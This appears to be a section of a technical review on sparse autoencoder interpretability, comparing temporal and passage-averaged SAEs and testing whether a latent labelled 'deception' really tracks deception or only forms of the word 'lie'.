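| Measure | Temporal SAE | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Variance explained, Pythia-160M | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Label score, Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Label score, Pythia-160M | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Feature absorption was slightly higher than in the Matryoshka SAE (0.24 compared with 0.22). Training also needs more memory, because each token has to be loaded with its neighbor. The drawback was clearer when Bhalla and colleagues pushed the method further by comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbor. Accuracy rose by 11 points on context but fell by 10 on syntax.

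On Gemma-2-2B, all three kinds of SAE have the same label score, even though the probes found more semantic information in the temporal one. This is further evidence that label scores don't measure abstraction.

### Training on whole passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested whether latents depend on cue words. They trained several kinds of SAE on Qwen3.5-9B, including a temporal SAE and a Mean-Chunk SAE, which reconstructs the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. In each SAE, they searched for a latent that detects backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. They then rewrote passages to remove cues such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan.

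The Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the latents from the temporal SAE and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE detected less than 5%. The temporal SAE had the best average detection on the original passages across five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, but its backtracking latent apparently depended on the cues. The comparison used only one latent per SAE, so it doesn't show how temporal latents behave in general. It does show that a latent from an SAE designed to capture meaning can still depend on a few words.

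Wang and colleagues also drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain them. 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. The rest aren't all token-level, since latents with no consistent pattern also fail the test.

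Averaging discards detail about individual tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on the average activation over each turn in a conversation. Its error in reconstructing individual token activations was 1.8 times their average squared size, worse than predicting zero everywhere. A language model given the labels of a turn's active latents picked the right turn from ten candidates 73.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the best method using an ordinary SAE. But the turn-averaged labels described the turn more completely in 79.7% of direct comparisons with that method.

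Averaging also makes labels harder to check. For an ordinary SAE, Der and colleagues mark the active tokens for the explainer. For the turn-averaged SAE, they can give the explainer only the whole turn and a single activation, which don't show which words matter. One of their labels is "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", for a latent active on a wrong answer to such a puzzle. If the model usually gets these puzzles wrong, the same label would fit a latent that responds to the puzzles whether or not the answer is right.

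Other designs have similar aims. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each latent learns how long to stay active, so nobody has to choose a high-level group in advance. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) replaces random tokens with a placeholder before the text enters the model, to discourage latents from relying on shortcuts. The lookup table that Dooms and Wilhelm added to their SAEs also means that fewer latents represent single tokens.

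### Checking a latent labelled "deception"

Researchers can test a label before relying on it, whatever the training method. The following example combines four tests from earlier sections, using an invented latent and invented results.

The first step is to measure how much the latent labelled "deception" depends on particular tokens. Forms of the word "lie" account for 93% of its total activation. It is active on 96% of occurrences of "lied" but only 50% of occurrences of "lying", so something besides the string must affect whether it activates.

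The second step is to insert a trigger token into unrelated text. Adding "lied" to 100 ordinary excerpts activates the latent in 85 of them, while adding "walked" to the same excerpts activates it in one. So the word "lied" is usually enough to activate the latent, and the result for "walked" makes it unlikely that the latent is only responding to disrupted text.

The third step is to paraphrase texts about deception, first with a synonym such as "deceived" and then with no word for deception at all. The paraphrases could include other languages, since Karne proposes drawing examples from several. The fourth step is to write close negatives, in which "lie" appears but nobody deceives anyone. The results for these texts, along with 50 ordinary activating examples, are:

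| 50 texts of each kind | Example | Latent active on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone lies, and the text uses the word | "He lied about his age" | 47 |
| Nobody lies, but the text uses the word | "She has never lied to us" | 45 |
| The word has its other sense | "The dog was lying by the fire" | 3 |
| Someone deceives, with a synonym | "He deceived the buyer" | 6 |
| Someone deceives, with no word for it | "He sold the brass ring as gold" | 4 |

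The original label, "deception", correctly predicts 44% of the 250 texts, while "forms of the word 'lie'" correctly predicts 74% and "forms of the word 'lie' when it refers to untruths" correctly predicts 92%. In a standard detection test where 45 of 50 activating texts and one of 50 random texts were about deception, "deception" would have scored 94%.

The narrowest label that fits the test results is "forms of the word 'lie' when it refers to untruths, even if nobody is lying". As a semantic regex, it would be `@{:context untruths:}([:lexeme lie:])`. An auditor who reads this label will know not to use the latent as a general deception detector. The label could still be wrong in ways that nobody tested, for example if the latent responds only in stories.

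### What the checks cost

Measuring token dependence takes almost no extra work, because the labelling pipeline has already recorded the activations. It only has to add them up for each token and count how often each token occurs.

Insertion takes little compute for one latent. The example uses 200 excerpts, or 6,400 tokens if each excerpt has 32. Repeating this for every latent in an SAE with 16,384 latents would take about 105 million tokens, roughly ten times the text that Paulo and colleagues used for labelling.

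Paraphrases and close negatives need new text. The example needs 200 new texts, or about 8,000 tokens at 40 tokens each. At the GPT-4o-mini prices that Boggust and colleagues list, writing them would cost about half a cent, nearly 30 times as much as an ordinary label. Having people check the texts would cost far more. At ten seconds per text, checking would take 33 minutes per latent, or about 9,000 hours for the whole SAE.

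It therefore makes sense to measure token dependence for every latent and run the other tests only on selected ones. Good candidates are latents that someone plans to monitor or use for steering, and latents whose label names a concept even though most of their activation falls on a few tokens.

The standard methods, as described, don't include insertion, paraphrases or deliberately chosen close negatives. The Neuronpedia methods that Boggust and colleagues reproduce score labels against text taken from other latents, which they treat as roughly equivalent to random text. The SAEBench test that Bhalla and colleagues use is also a form of detection.

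### The case for loose labels

A reasonable argument for leaving labels loose is that they help with searching. Someone looking for latents related to deception in a large SAE needs a short list to start from. The label "deception" puts the invented latent on that list. If the label mentioned only forms of the word "lie", a keyword search for "deception" would miss it. The researcher can rule out a false lead with a minute of reading, but may never look at a latent that is missing from the list. Loose labels are also cheap to produce. Boggust and colleagues estimate that, at GPT-4o-mini prices, the 20-excerpt prompt could label every latent in their GPT-2 SAEs for $54.

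Bhalla and colleagues used a temporal SAE to study a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two chatbot responses. Some latents that were more active on the rejected responses had relevant labels, such as "crime and malicious activities". Others had labels that seemed unrelated, including "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases". When the researchers read the examples, they found that the rejected responses were often longer. In a check of 1,000 pairs, rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones averaged 38. None of the labels mentioned length, but they helped the researchers find the texts that showed this difference.

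This defence works only if someone reads the examples and the examples are varied. Reading the "bank" latent's top ten excerpts would only reinforce the financial label. The defence also fails when a program uses the labels directly, for example to trigger a monitoring alarm or to count how many latents concern a topic for a study.

Databases could store both kinds of description. The entry for the invented latent could keep "deception" as a search term and separately list the narrower label, its level and the tests it has passed. Most latents would have no tests listed, so readers would know that their labels are only guesses.
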